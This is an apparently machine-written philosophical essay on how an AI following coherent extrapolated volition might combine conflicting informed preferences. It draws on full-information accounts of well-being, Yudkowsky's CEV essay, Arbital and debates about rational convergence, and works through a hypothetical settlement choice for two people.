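# Combining conflicting values when no single informed viewpoint can appreciate them all

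## Extrapolated preferences and the need to compare lives

To extrapolate a person's preferences is to work out what she would want after specified changes, such as more knowledge, longer reflection or better self-control. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain what makes something good for a person. More recently, people who study how a very capable AI ought to behave have adopted it, because an AI that carried out people's present wishes would also carry out the mistaken ones. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 suggestion that an AI act on the wishes that humans would share if their preferences were extrapolated.

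Any procedure for extrapolating preferences has to compare outcomes, including whole ways of life. People value ways of life that cannot coexist in one place, and no single mind, however well informed, may be able to appreciate them all. Appreciating a life takes more than knowing facts about it. It means grasping what the life is like and what makes it valuable to the person who lives it. Can anyone still rank such outcomes, or choose between them without a ranking?

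### From actual wishes to informed advice

Actual wishes mislead because people form them in ignorance. In a post on the forum LessWrong that compares CEV with related ideas in philosophy, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 give the example of a man who wants to drink from a glass that he believes holds water but that actually holds bleach. The obvious fix is to go by what the man would want if he knew what was in the glass.

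The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of this repair in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that what a person desires is only her "apparent good", since it may disappoint her when she gets it. He also denied that a lack of later regret would prove she had chosen well, because some conduct changes what people want, and a man may live until death as a "contented pig" without ever wishing he had become something better. Sidgwick therefore proposed that a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. He accepted this formula as intelligible, but found it rather paradoxical that something so elaborate should be what people ordinarily mean by someone's good. He thought it closer to common sense to speak of what a person would desire if his desires were in harmony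 with reason.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) traces the same project partly to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. The requirement that the judge know both options causes most of the trouble when the options are lives.

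John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), discussed this under the heading "deliberative rationality". For Rawls, a person's good is the plan she would settle on if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about how living out each of the plans open to her would go. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts her desires with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. The desires that survive count as rational. Only the information may change her desires, without praise or blame from a therapist. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells one of Brandt's cases, in which a Harvard professor weighs an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy.

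These views, called full-information accounts, hold that what is good for a person is what she would want, or want herself to want, if fully informed. Loeb (1995) attributes their lasting appeal to two intuitions about value, one about motivation and the other about knowledge, though he thinks people should ultimately reject the theories. The accounts naturally appeal to someone choosing between lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins from the common thought that people could evaluate their options effectively if they had enough information about them at the same time.

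However, becoming fully informed can itself change what a person wants. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed counterpart already knows and has no wish to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a more extreme case, in which an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire for hard problems has little bearing on what would make a good life for the labourer. Philosophers call the underlying mistake the conditional fallacy, which is to define a thing by what would be true under certain conditions while overlooking that those conditions would change the thing itself. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Peter Railton's theory as designed to avoid it.

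Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, added a step in which the informed self gives advice. An actual individual, A, becomes A+ when given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton judges what is good for A by what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, not by what A+ wants for himself.

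Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this by introspection. Lonnie-Plus can see that milk, being hard to digest, would make matters worse and that clear fluids would soon help. He can also see how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Whatever Lonnie-Plus might like to drink himself, he would want to want the clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. The same reasoning resolves the cinema case. A+ already has all the information there is, so he has no use for more, but he could still want to want it if he were in A's position. Railton admitted that A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires when giving such advice, and he compared this to the way an instrument can disturb what it measures.

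Shemmer raises the harder objection that Railton gave no rule for how A+ should turn his own desires into recommendations for a person with different ones. Stipulating that A+ is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence is concern for someone's well-being, which the account is supposed to explain. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. The informed self now thinks it desirable that his actual self convert too. The actual self finds this unreasonable, even after hearing what his informed self would like.

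### Defining value and estimating it

Railton meant to define what is good for a person. Someone designing an AI can use extrapolation just to estimate what is good for people, well enough to act. Muehlhauser and crazy88 rest much of their case on this difference. A definition has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case, so one clear counterexample can ruin it. CEV uses extrapolation only to help an AI learn, "to some reasonable but not necessarily perfect level of accuracy", what is of value to someone. Similarly, a thermometer that reads half a degree high is still useful, even though it would be wrong to define temperature as whatever that thermometer reads.

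In a comment under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky used chess to explain what an AI designer needs. A computable test for a winning position helps a programmer in a way that the instruction to make good moves does not, because the programmer can try to approximate the test even if no computer can search every line of play. Extrapolation would ideally work the same way. The AI builds a predictive model of how a man decides, separates what he ultimately values from what he believes about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model first predicts that he will reach for the bleach, and then, with the beliefs corrected, that he will ask for water. Yudkowsky warned that a real model of human decisions would be a mess, and that nobody should expect such a simple operation to get coherent advice out of it.

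Some errors in an estimate matter more than others. An AI that misjudges which tea the man prefers has done him little harm if it has kept him from the bleach. Errors that all favour one way of life are more serious, particularly when the decision cannot be reversed. An estimate can be slightly wrong only if there is a right answer. If no fact settles which of two lives is better for someone, an AI that reports a winner has made up the comparison, and a better method of estimating would not solve the problem.

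Prediction is also harder than it looks in the bleach case. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, another unhappy traveller, who feels like turning on a radio that has only boring news. Unknown to him, there is a music festival near his apartment. An observer has three ways to judge whether the informed David would want him to go, and each has a problem. Saying that music is good for David assumes what the analysis should establish. Relying on his existing love of music ties his good to his present state of mind, and leaves out people who would love music but have never heard any. Relying on tastes he would acquire once informed leaves it unclear why those tastes should matter to a man who feels nothing for music now. Zhuang directs the argument at Railton's definition, but an AI would face the last two problems too, since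 it has to base its predictions on some version of David.

A prior question is why informed desires should have any special authority. David Enoch put it in *Why Idealize?* (2005) to subjectivists, who hold that a thing is good for a person because she desires it. He compared idealisation to changing a watch's batteries, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Subjectivists think that desires do make things good, so it is unclear what better-informed desires would get right. Enoch suspected that subjectivists idealise only to patch a theory that gives bad answers when applied to actual desires. Sobel replies that there are independent facts to get right about what each option would be like. A desire that rests on a false picture is for the option as the person imagines it. Someone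 running a careful ice-cream tasting has the taster cleanse the palate between samples in order to respond to the flavour itself, and this requires no prior view about which flavour ought to win. Enoch answered in a further paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey has argued that critics and defenders both overlook how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be.

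Sobel's reply seems right about the bleach, and about most cases where a person lacks some plain fact. But Sobel himself says that this justification doesn't cover an idealisation that cannot guarantee an accurate forecast of the options. If an informed version of a person sees one life clearly and another only from outside, her preference between them is partly a response to something she has misimagined. Someone who uses extrapolation only as an estimate can give Enoch the watch-owner's answer, that better information makes the estimate more reliable, but this leaves open what is being estimated.

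### A settlement for Miriam and Daniel

Suppose that an AI is to plan a settlement where two people, Miriam and Daniel, will live. It can bring about one of four futures:

- **A** is an enclosed, observant religious community.
- **B** is an open city whose life revolves around the arts.
- **C** is a mixed town with a thinner version of each.
- **D** is C with a worse water supply.

Miriam might learn about these futures by spending years inside a community like A, keeping its calendar and studying its texts, and come out devoted to that life. She might instead spend the years among painters and musicians and come out devoted to B. The same goes for Daniel. Neither route has to involve a false belief or a mistake in reasoning. Each would produce an informed version of the person, meaning a hypothetical version that results from one way of carrying out the extrapolation. One person may have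 several informed versions. Railton hoped that one could reach A+ by many small corrections of belief, but only if their order made no difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'" and which is not true for Miriam.

To plan for her, an AI needs some ordering of the four futures. The notation *x* ≽ *y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*. If *x* ≽ *y* holds and *y* ≽ *x* does not, *x* is better than *y*. If both hold, the two are equally good. A ranking is complete if at least one of the two holds for every pair of outcomes, and partial if it leaves some pairs uncompared because neither holds. For example, a ranking that only places C above D is partial, but the AI can still use it to rule out building D when it could build C.

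A gap in a ranking is different from a tie. If A and C were equally good, A would be better than D, because C is better than D. If A and C are uncompared, A and D may be uncompared too, despite D's worse water. Railton used the views of A+ to rank what is better or worse for a person, A. He was untroubled by the possibility of ties for best, but worried more that the description of A+ might not be definite enough to determine what A+ would want.

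To plan the settlement, the AI has to extrapolate each person and combine the results. Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote a proposal by Nick Tarleton in which the AI first extrapolates each individual fully, and the extrapolated people then negotiate.

The first task can leave some options uncompared even before Daniel is considered. One informed version of Miriam prefers A to B, and another prefers B to A. Both prefer C to D because they would rather have good water. The extrapolation therefore ranks C above D for Miriam, but it can't compare A and B unless there is some reason to trust one version over the other or some way to weigh them.

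Suppose that the first task goes perfectly and extrapolation gives both Miriam and Daniel a complete ranking. From best to worst, Miriam's is A, C, D, B and Daniel's is B, C, D, A. They agree only that C is better than D. The Pareto rule ranks one outcome above another if everyone concerned prefers it, so the AI can use it to rank that pair but not the other five. More information would not help, because neither ranking rests on a mistake. The AI would need some way to weigh what Miriam gains against what Daniel loses.

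The two gaps may be more closely related than they look. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that weighing one person's viewpoints at different times raises a version of the worry about comparing well-being between people. Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's view that this worry arises as much within one person as between two, a view Gibbard traces back to the nineteenth century. If Gibbard is right, an AI that could decide between A and B for Miriam alone would already have solved much of the problem of deciding for Miriam and Daniel.

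## How coherent extrapolated volition treats conflicting wishes

Miriam and Daniel agree about the water supply and little else. An AI that followed CEV would have to extrapolate both of their wishes, measure how far those wishes agree, and decide how to handle the conflicts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes how this might work for all of humanity. The essay is informal and gives no formulas. Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of it within days, and left both the original rules and the correction in the text.

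### What the extrapolation changes

Yudkowsky distinguished a person's decision from what he called their volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To find a person's volition, an AI starts from a detailed model of their mind and works out what would follow from four changes.

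The first two conditions are that people "knew more" and "thought faster". Fred's boxes are an example of knowing more. For thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagined someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also used "thought faster" to include thinking more cleverly. In both examples the person's goal, the diamond or the banana, stays the same.

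The third change, that people "were more the people we wished we were", goes further by letting some of a person's desires overrule others. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Fred's real motive is hatred, and he has made up the justification. But he also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The authority for overruling Fred's desire to kill comes from his own wishes about what kind of person to be.

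The fourth change is that people "had grown up farther together". People influence one another, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model that influence rather than extrapolate who each person would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. He also hoped that social life would make the extrapolated people kinder. The AI could leave out influences that people would not want it to extrapolate, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

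Under the rest of the definition, the AI acts on the results where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes support each other. People's wishes about the procedure count too, for example if Fred wants the AI to ignore one of his desires.

For Miriam, more knowledge and thought would settle which water supply is safe. They might not settle whether to live in the religious community (A) or the city of the arts (B), and her wish to be a better person might make the choice harder if she hasn't decided what that would mean. Yudkowsky saw that becoming a better person could either reduce uncertainty or increase it. A man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But someone unsure what sort of person to become may carry that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of other decisions.

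### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is unpredictability in a person's volition, as when a woman has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events the AI cannot foresee. Her volition could also contain a contradiction, which is called muddle. For example, she might not want the banana once she had it, but complain indignantly if she did not get one. Knowing the future perfectly would not help anyone please her in that case.

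Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible rather than annoying or outrageous.

Miriam's two informed versions are a case of spread, because one prefers A, the other prefers B, and each is consistent. She would be muddled if living in either A or B made her long for the other. Someone could resolve the spread by finding a reason to trust one version, or by waiting to see how she turns out. If she were muddled, she would regret either choice.

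### How the original rules score agreement

Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many extrapolated people whose wishes on the matter are neither muddled nor spread out, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or "more settled philosophy". It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A majority can therefore lose; in his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

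He described the variables as quantitative but gave no way to measure them. He did not specify in the essay how much emotion offsets a given amount of muddle, or how to tell whether one person's wish is stronger than another's. Applying the rule therefore requires already having the comparison between people that an AI would need to weigh Miriam's gain against Daniel's loss.

The weighting also favours people whose informed versions agree with one another. Suppose Miriam's informed versions divide evenly between A and B, while all of Daniel's prefer B. Her wishes cancel out, so only his affect the result. This may be fair, since she could be happy in either place, but it gives a person who could come to love several ways of life less say than someone who could love only one. For the same reason, a tradition that trains its members never to doubt it would be given more weight.

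Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more consensus to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to rule a narrow range out, and to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Distance, muddle and spread weaken the case for doing something faster than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would hugely value cheesecake, for reasons nobody can understand today. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

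This caution helps in the settlement case. Daniel objects strongly to A, Miriam objects strongly to B, and both would rather have C, the mixed town, than D, the same town with worse water. If their objections are enough to exclude A, B and D, C remains, although neither of them ranked it first. This works because both can tolerate C. If each of them disliked C nearly as much as the other's favourite, their objections would exclude every option.

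Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop rather than guess when spread and muddle grow too large. It would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He accepted that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense, in which case making the AI produce an answer would mean answering a different question. He thought an approximate result could be enough for what he called emergency first aid to civilisation, such as 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on a proposition. He also guessed that people's volitions would agree most where the need was most obvious. Most people want clean water, but the case for a city of the arts over a religious community is less obvious.

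### Why Yudkowsky demoted the rules

Later in the essay, Yudkowsky separated two purposes that he had treated as one. CEV could be a starting procedure, which he called an initial dynamic, for finding out what people would want to replace it with, whether another AI, a legislature or a constitution. CEV could also describe a society that people would enjoy living in, a "Nice Place to Live". He decided that his rules about coherence and influence belonged to the second purpose, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they did not interfere with its task.

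His reason was that requiring broad consensus would entrench the programmers' first attempt at a starting procedure, because people would need broad consensus to replace it. In a settled society, the same requirement protects people from each other. He noted that compromise is itself a rule about how to make rules, and that people can hardly get rid of it if they have to compromise on whether to do so. He therefore wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely.

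The revision makes minorities less safe. If eighty people like Daniel and twenty like Miriam were to live in the settlement, the strong objections of the twenty could block B under the original rules. Under the revision, the eighty might first change the rules so that those objections no longer count. Yudkowsky called a similar case, in which 80% of extrapolated humanity votes to disenfranchise the other 20%, "a real possibility". He still refused to write a list of rights into the starting procedure, because he thought this would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people would put a bill of rights into whatever came next. For protection in the meantime, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it.

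The 60% and 10% figures illustrate a rule that Yudkowsky had withdrawn from the starting procedure unless it proved harmless there, though they are still cited as if they were CEV's voting rule. He did not say how strong a win must be before it can rewrite everything, so the essay contains no settled method for handling conflict.

### Leaving disagreements alone

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, answers a question readers often asked about what happens if people's extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. It says that if they fail to cohere on some matters, the AI should ignore those matters. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. So the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and stay out of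 decisions about pizza toppings.

If the AI found no agreement even about avoiding destruction by a paperclip maximizer, then according to Arbital, its designers chose a silly way to extrapolate people's wishes. They could try another way, but they shouldn't try a dozen, because a definition that passed after so many failures would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky set a similar limit in 2004. He would let an AI vary how far it extrapolated and try carrying out the process in two different orders, but he would give up if people's wishes still failed to cohere.

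The article treats inconsistency within one person in the same relaxed way. Suppose someone choosing a pizza topping prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits all three preferences. Refusing to deal with her wouldn't help, but a friend could ask which she would pick if offered all three, or let her choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

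When two people want juice and there can be only one kind, a helper should bring a safe juice that both like. If there isn't one, the helper should look for a juice that the first person likes and the second is "meh about", then "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". Arbital describes this as about as helpful as anyone could be in the circumstances.

Neither piece of advice carries over easily to the settlement. The AI can leave pizza toppings alone because each person can eat her own pizza. But Miriam and Daniel will live in the same place, and that place will change even if the AI does nothing. If the site lies next to a growing city, newcomers will probably turn it into something like B. If a religious community owns most of the surrounding land, the result may be closer to A. If the AI could plan the settlement but declines to, it lets one of them win without comparing their claims.

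Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where people had not yet made up their minds, but waiting is not neutral either, because one option can close while another stays open. An enclosed religious community could later admit outsiders far more easily than a large city of strangers could become an enclosed community. He recognised a version of this problem in his own position as a designer when he wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

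A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that greater wealth would resolve such conflicts. People who want happy, normal lives may all get them if wealth grows enough. But many people also have preferences about the world beyond their own lives, and satisfying any of these uses resources that someone else wanted for another purpose. An AI may be able to let Miriam live devoutly if that is all she wants, but if she wants devotion to be widespread, it cannot satisfy both her and Daniel.

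The juice example assumes that the helper knows what each person likes and what each merely tolerates. A ranking does not contain this information. Both Miriam and Daniel rank C second, but second place may be delightful or barely bearable. One way to find out is to ask each of them about gambles. For Miriam, let *m* be the chance of getting A, with B as the alternative, that she would find exactly as good as getting C for certain. For Daniel, let *d* be the chance of getting B, with A as the alternative, that he would find exactly as good as C. A fair coin between A and B gives each of them a one-half chance of their favourite, so there are three possibilities:

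- If *m* and *d* are both above ½, both prefer C to the coin, and the Pareto rule selects C.
- If both are below ½, both prefer the coin to C, and the Pareto rule selects the coin.
- If one is above ½ and the other below, they disagree about whether to toss the coin at all.

In the first two cases, the AI can choose between C and the coin without deciding whose wishes are stronger. In the third, where for example *m* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.3, Miriam wants the mixed town and Daniel wants to gamble. Flipping a coin to decide whether to flip the coin gives Daniel half of what he asked for, and Miriam can object to it for the same reason she objected to the first toss. The coin also seems less harmless here than it does with juice, because the loser lives with the result for decades.

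### Extrapolating people together or one at a time

So far Miriam and Daniel have arrived with finished rankings, as though the AI had extrapolated each of them alone. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), which shares its title with Yudkowsky's essay, presents CEV as a way to discover what goals people would want an AI to have, so that nobody has to program in a particular moral theory. The paper also describes parts of the proposal that remained underspecified. Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote a variant from Tarleton in which the AI extrapolates individuals fully before they negotiate. This departs from Yudkowsky's "grown up farther together", where people influence one another while their values are still developing.

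Separate extrapolation keeps the disagreement visible. If Miriam's informed version wants A and Daniel's wants B, the AI can record whose wish is whose and what each gives up in a settlement. Joint extrapolation may end with both wanting C and no record of whether they learned from each other or one wore the other down.

On the other hand, it isn't clear that anyone has a separate volition to find. Miriam would learn much of what she knows about a life in the arts from people like Daniel, and her wishes are partly about other people and how they would respond to her. An AI that removed all this influence would return to the problem of the padded cell. If the AI instead stopped the influence at some point, its designers would have to decide which influences belong to Miriam. Her parents and teachers have already shaped her, so the designers would need a reason to include their influence and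 exclude that of her future neighbours.

Yudkowsky had another objection to starting from individual volitions. If the AI gave each individual her own wish, the programmers would have to permanently decide what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. People could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but he thought they could not do the reverse. This objection has less force against Tarleton's variant, provided that the negotiators may also change the terms of negotiation. Even so, someone has to choose the first terms, including what happens if Miriam and Daniel fail to agree (the coin flip in the juice example).

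A forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, suggests another order, in which the AI would first combine people's present wishes into a coherent volition and then extrapolate the result. People could then compromise as mildly as they do in everyday life, before their ideals diverge. However, the compromise would include their present mistakes, because they would reach it before learning the facts. The AI would also be extrapolating a compromise that belongs to nobody. We can ask what Miriam would want if she knew more, but it is harder to ask this about a compromise between her and Daniel, since no single mind holds the beliefs that the AI is supposed to correct.

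### Would well-informed people agree?

How much this matters depends on how much disagreement would survive extrapolation. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect less than people might fear. People disagree because they guess differently about facts, reason badly, have impulses they would rather not have, and make decisions they would not want the AI to count. Extrapolation removes some of each kind of disagreement. He added that goodwill accumulates across people but hatred does not. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, he wrote, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes add up like the photons in a laser.

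The argument from error is sound within its limits, and it would settle the question of the water. The argument from goodwill depends on people agreeing about what is good for someone. Miriam might want Daniel to live in A because she loves him, while he wants her to live in B for the same reason. They would still disagree about what to build, despite their goodwill.

Michael Smith defended a bolder hope in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that all fully rational beings would come to want the same things. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) summarises his view as holding that what a person has reason to do depends on what a fully rational agent would want her to do. If fully rational agents wanted different things, no reasons of this kind would hold for everyone. Smith supported his hope by pointing to a historical tendency towards agreement. People who share it can also compare values with a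 priori beliefs, such as those of mathematics, on which thinkers would plausibly agree if they made their beliefs complete and coherent.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, separated two claims in Smith's book. One is that statements about reasons can be true only if the desires of fully rational beings would converge. The other is that people have some grounds for confidence that they would. Sobel argued that Smith had adequately justified neither. The first claim does not support the second, since if reasons require convergence and desires do not converge, there are no such reasons. Hubin was similarly pessimistic about convergence. He thought that anyone who believes in reasons should therefore doubt either Smith's account of them or his insistence that they are the same for everyone.

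The comparison with mathematics also seems weakest for disagreements like Miriam and Daniel's, where an AI would need it most. When two mathematicians disagree about a proof, one of them can usually find the faulty step, but Miriam and Daniel can compare notes indefinitely without finding one. Smith (2024) also argues, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, that his 1994 book gave the wrong answer about what makes intrinsic desires (desires for something for its own sake) open to reasoned criticism. He now looks for a better answer in the nature of agency. This does not amount to giving up convergence, but a designer who used the 1994 argument would be relying on an account of criticism that Smith now rejects.

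Rational people might still be in conflict even if their desires converged. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (Howard 2024) examines an apparent tension between Smith's convergence claim and his acceptance of reasons that depend on who a person is, such as a parent's reasons concerning her own child. Two parents may agree that parents should put their own children first, and then compete for the last place at a school. Miriam and Daniel might likewise agree that people should be able to live in the tradition that formed them, which would give one of them a reason to choose A and the other a reason to choose B.

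CEV does not need Smith's claim, since it deals with human beings and Yudkowsky expected them to share a great deal of psychology. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* accepts that human minds are close together compared with all possible minds, but argues that they are much closer on everyday choices than on large ones. The ideologies of a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian do not predict which of them is polite or compassionate in daily life. They are better predictors of how each person votes and which charities each supports, and best of all predict how each would redesign the universe with unlimited power. The post claims that in almost every case one person's paradise would be hell for the others. It concludes that coherence becomes harder as extrapolation goes further, because the wish to be a better person draws on these distant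 ideals.

A commenter on the post replied that the AI would model how people respond to particular, lived-in situations, which would remove most of the influence of abstract ideals. This would help with the libertarian who has never tried to live in his own utopia. But Miriam's preference for A may come from years of living in such a community, and a model that replaced her slogans with concrete experience could leave her more firmly attached to A. Another commenter thought that social life makes people converge easily, and someone answered that behaviour converges quickly while values follow slowly, if at all.

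Yudkowsky's view and the post's are closer than they appear. More knowledge can remove disputes about facts while a stronger wish to be good sharpens disputes about ideals, and Yudkowsky had acknowledged that this wish could increase spread. Neither he nor the post had evidence about how the two effects balance. A settlement that decides how people will live for generations is close to the end of the scale where, according to the post, the most trouble is to be expected.

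### The axiom of rational convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, have made the most direct attack on the idea of convergence in AI alignment. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they argue that CEV treats all of humanity's moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They think that laws, courts, customs and other ways of managing conflict hold societies together despite real disagreement.

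As evidence, Leibo and colleagues retell a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's essay. Programmers from al-Qaeda, brilliant and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, are about to build the first superintelligent AI. They ask what advice would keep an atheist in their position from ruining the future, and decide to follow it themselves. In the essay, the programmers accept a procedure that extrapolates everyone's volition, but they still expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. Yudkowsky asks whether such cautious projects would have anything left to fight over, and answers that he doesn't know. Leibo and colleagues go further than the essay when they say that the two sides discover they agree on a single coherent extrapolated volition.

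The two sides therefore agree about how to decide while expecting different decisions. Arbital presents this as one of CEV's main attractions. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept an AI that follows the evidence, although each expects it to prove him right. The article adds that this agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer. It also describes as unlikely the idea that all humans have the same underlying moral questions. If they do not, the comparison fails at an important point, because the electron has a single mass and the scientist who was wrong about it learns something from the answer. Miriam and Daniel might both accept CEV because each expects to persuade the other, and then the one who lost might see no mistake to correct.

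In the group's next paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, free from bias and coercion, will end up with a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different, consistent geometry that suits the surface of a sphere better than a plane. They propose that researchers can likewise drop rational convergence and build an approach to AI safety that takes disagreement as permanent.

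As support, the paper cites disagreements that persist even when people have more education, information, time to think and freedom from domination. This is reasonable evidence against expecting quick agreement, but it doesn't show what would happen under extrapolation. No real population has had close to the knowledge and reflection that CEV assumes, so a believer in convergence can always say that people needed more. The same gap weakens Smith's appeal to history, since past agreement may have come as much from conquest, trade and imitation as from reasoning.

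The definition also fits CEV only loosely. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying moral theory to be found, and he planned for a result in which humanity wanted nothing coherent. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) likewise says it is inaccurate to think that CEV would require or produce complete agreement among humans on all issues. CEV needs enough convergence to give the AI something useful to do, and people can accept that much while rejecting the axiom. Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve from clashes between incompatible systems of value. The remaining dispute is about how many important questions involve such clashes.

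They also point out that standards for a good argument differ between communities. Some people trust repeated experiments, some trust deduction from axioms, and others trust sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or the consensus of a group. An AI needs some standard of good reasoning before it can work out what Miriam would think after more reflection. If it treats the elders' testimony like any other opinion, it may have largely decided between A and B before her reflection begins. Yudkowsky's provision that the AI should extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated reduces the problem, because Miriam can ask for her own standard. But the programmers still have to choose the standard the AI first uses to work out what she would ask for.

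### Growing up together

Having "grown up farther together" is supposed to bring people closer, but *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the phrase only obscures how hard this is. Suppose the AI runs the joint upbringing and reports that Miriam and Daniel now both want B. They may have discovered an agreement that was always implicit in what they cared about, or the upbringing may have produced it, in which case a different upbringing might have produced a different agreement.

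The post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues for the second reading of extrapolation in general. A hunter-gatherer wants to succeed in the hunt and lead his tribe. In other circumstances he might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cares about abstract conjectures. The post denies that either set of values is what he really wants, because his circumstances determine who he is. It suggests that extrapolation would probably give everyone the same new mental tools, designed to bring them into equilibrium with each other. Commenters reply that the AI would ask the informed person what his present self should want, which is Railton's step from desire to advice. This helps when the informed person has lost interest in a film only because he has already seen it. It helps less with the hunter, because the advice would still reflect a mathematician's values.

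People's later contentment with the result cannot show that the extrapolation revealed anything. In the same discussion, one commenter imagined redesigning dogs' lives and minds to make them happy, and thought the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Another warned against equating this outcome with what the dogs would willingly choose. Sidgwick likewise denied that a lack of later regret proves that someone chose well. If the joint upbringing turned Miriam into someone who loves B, her satisfaction with B would be part of that change.

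Yudkowsky's own terms suggest a better test, which is to vary the upbringing. The AI could run ten versions, changing who meets whom first, how many of the neighbours are devout, and who is a good talker. Miriam and Daniel might both come to want A in five versions and B in the other five. Every version would end in complete agreement, but neither option could be called what the two of them want, because the choice between A and B would depend on accidents. An AI that ran only one version would report perfect coherence, while an AI that ran all ten would find large spread and leave the question open. Yudkowsky said that the AI should extrapolate a spread-out range of possibilities instead of a single answer, so his proposal has room for this test.

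If nearly every version ended with both of them wanting C, the case for discovery would be much better, though still incomplete, because somebody has to decide which upbringings to include. Ten versions set in liberal cities might agree with each other but differ from ten set in religious towns. Yudkowsky would let people's extrapolated wishes decide which influences to leave out, but those wishes also come from an upbringing. He was also willing to vary how far the AI extrapolates until people's wishes cohere, which adds a bias because an AI that stops when it finds agreement will tend to find some. He saw this danger, so he allowed only a small search and specified that the AI should not force coherence where none exists.

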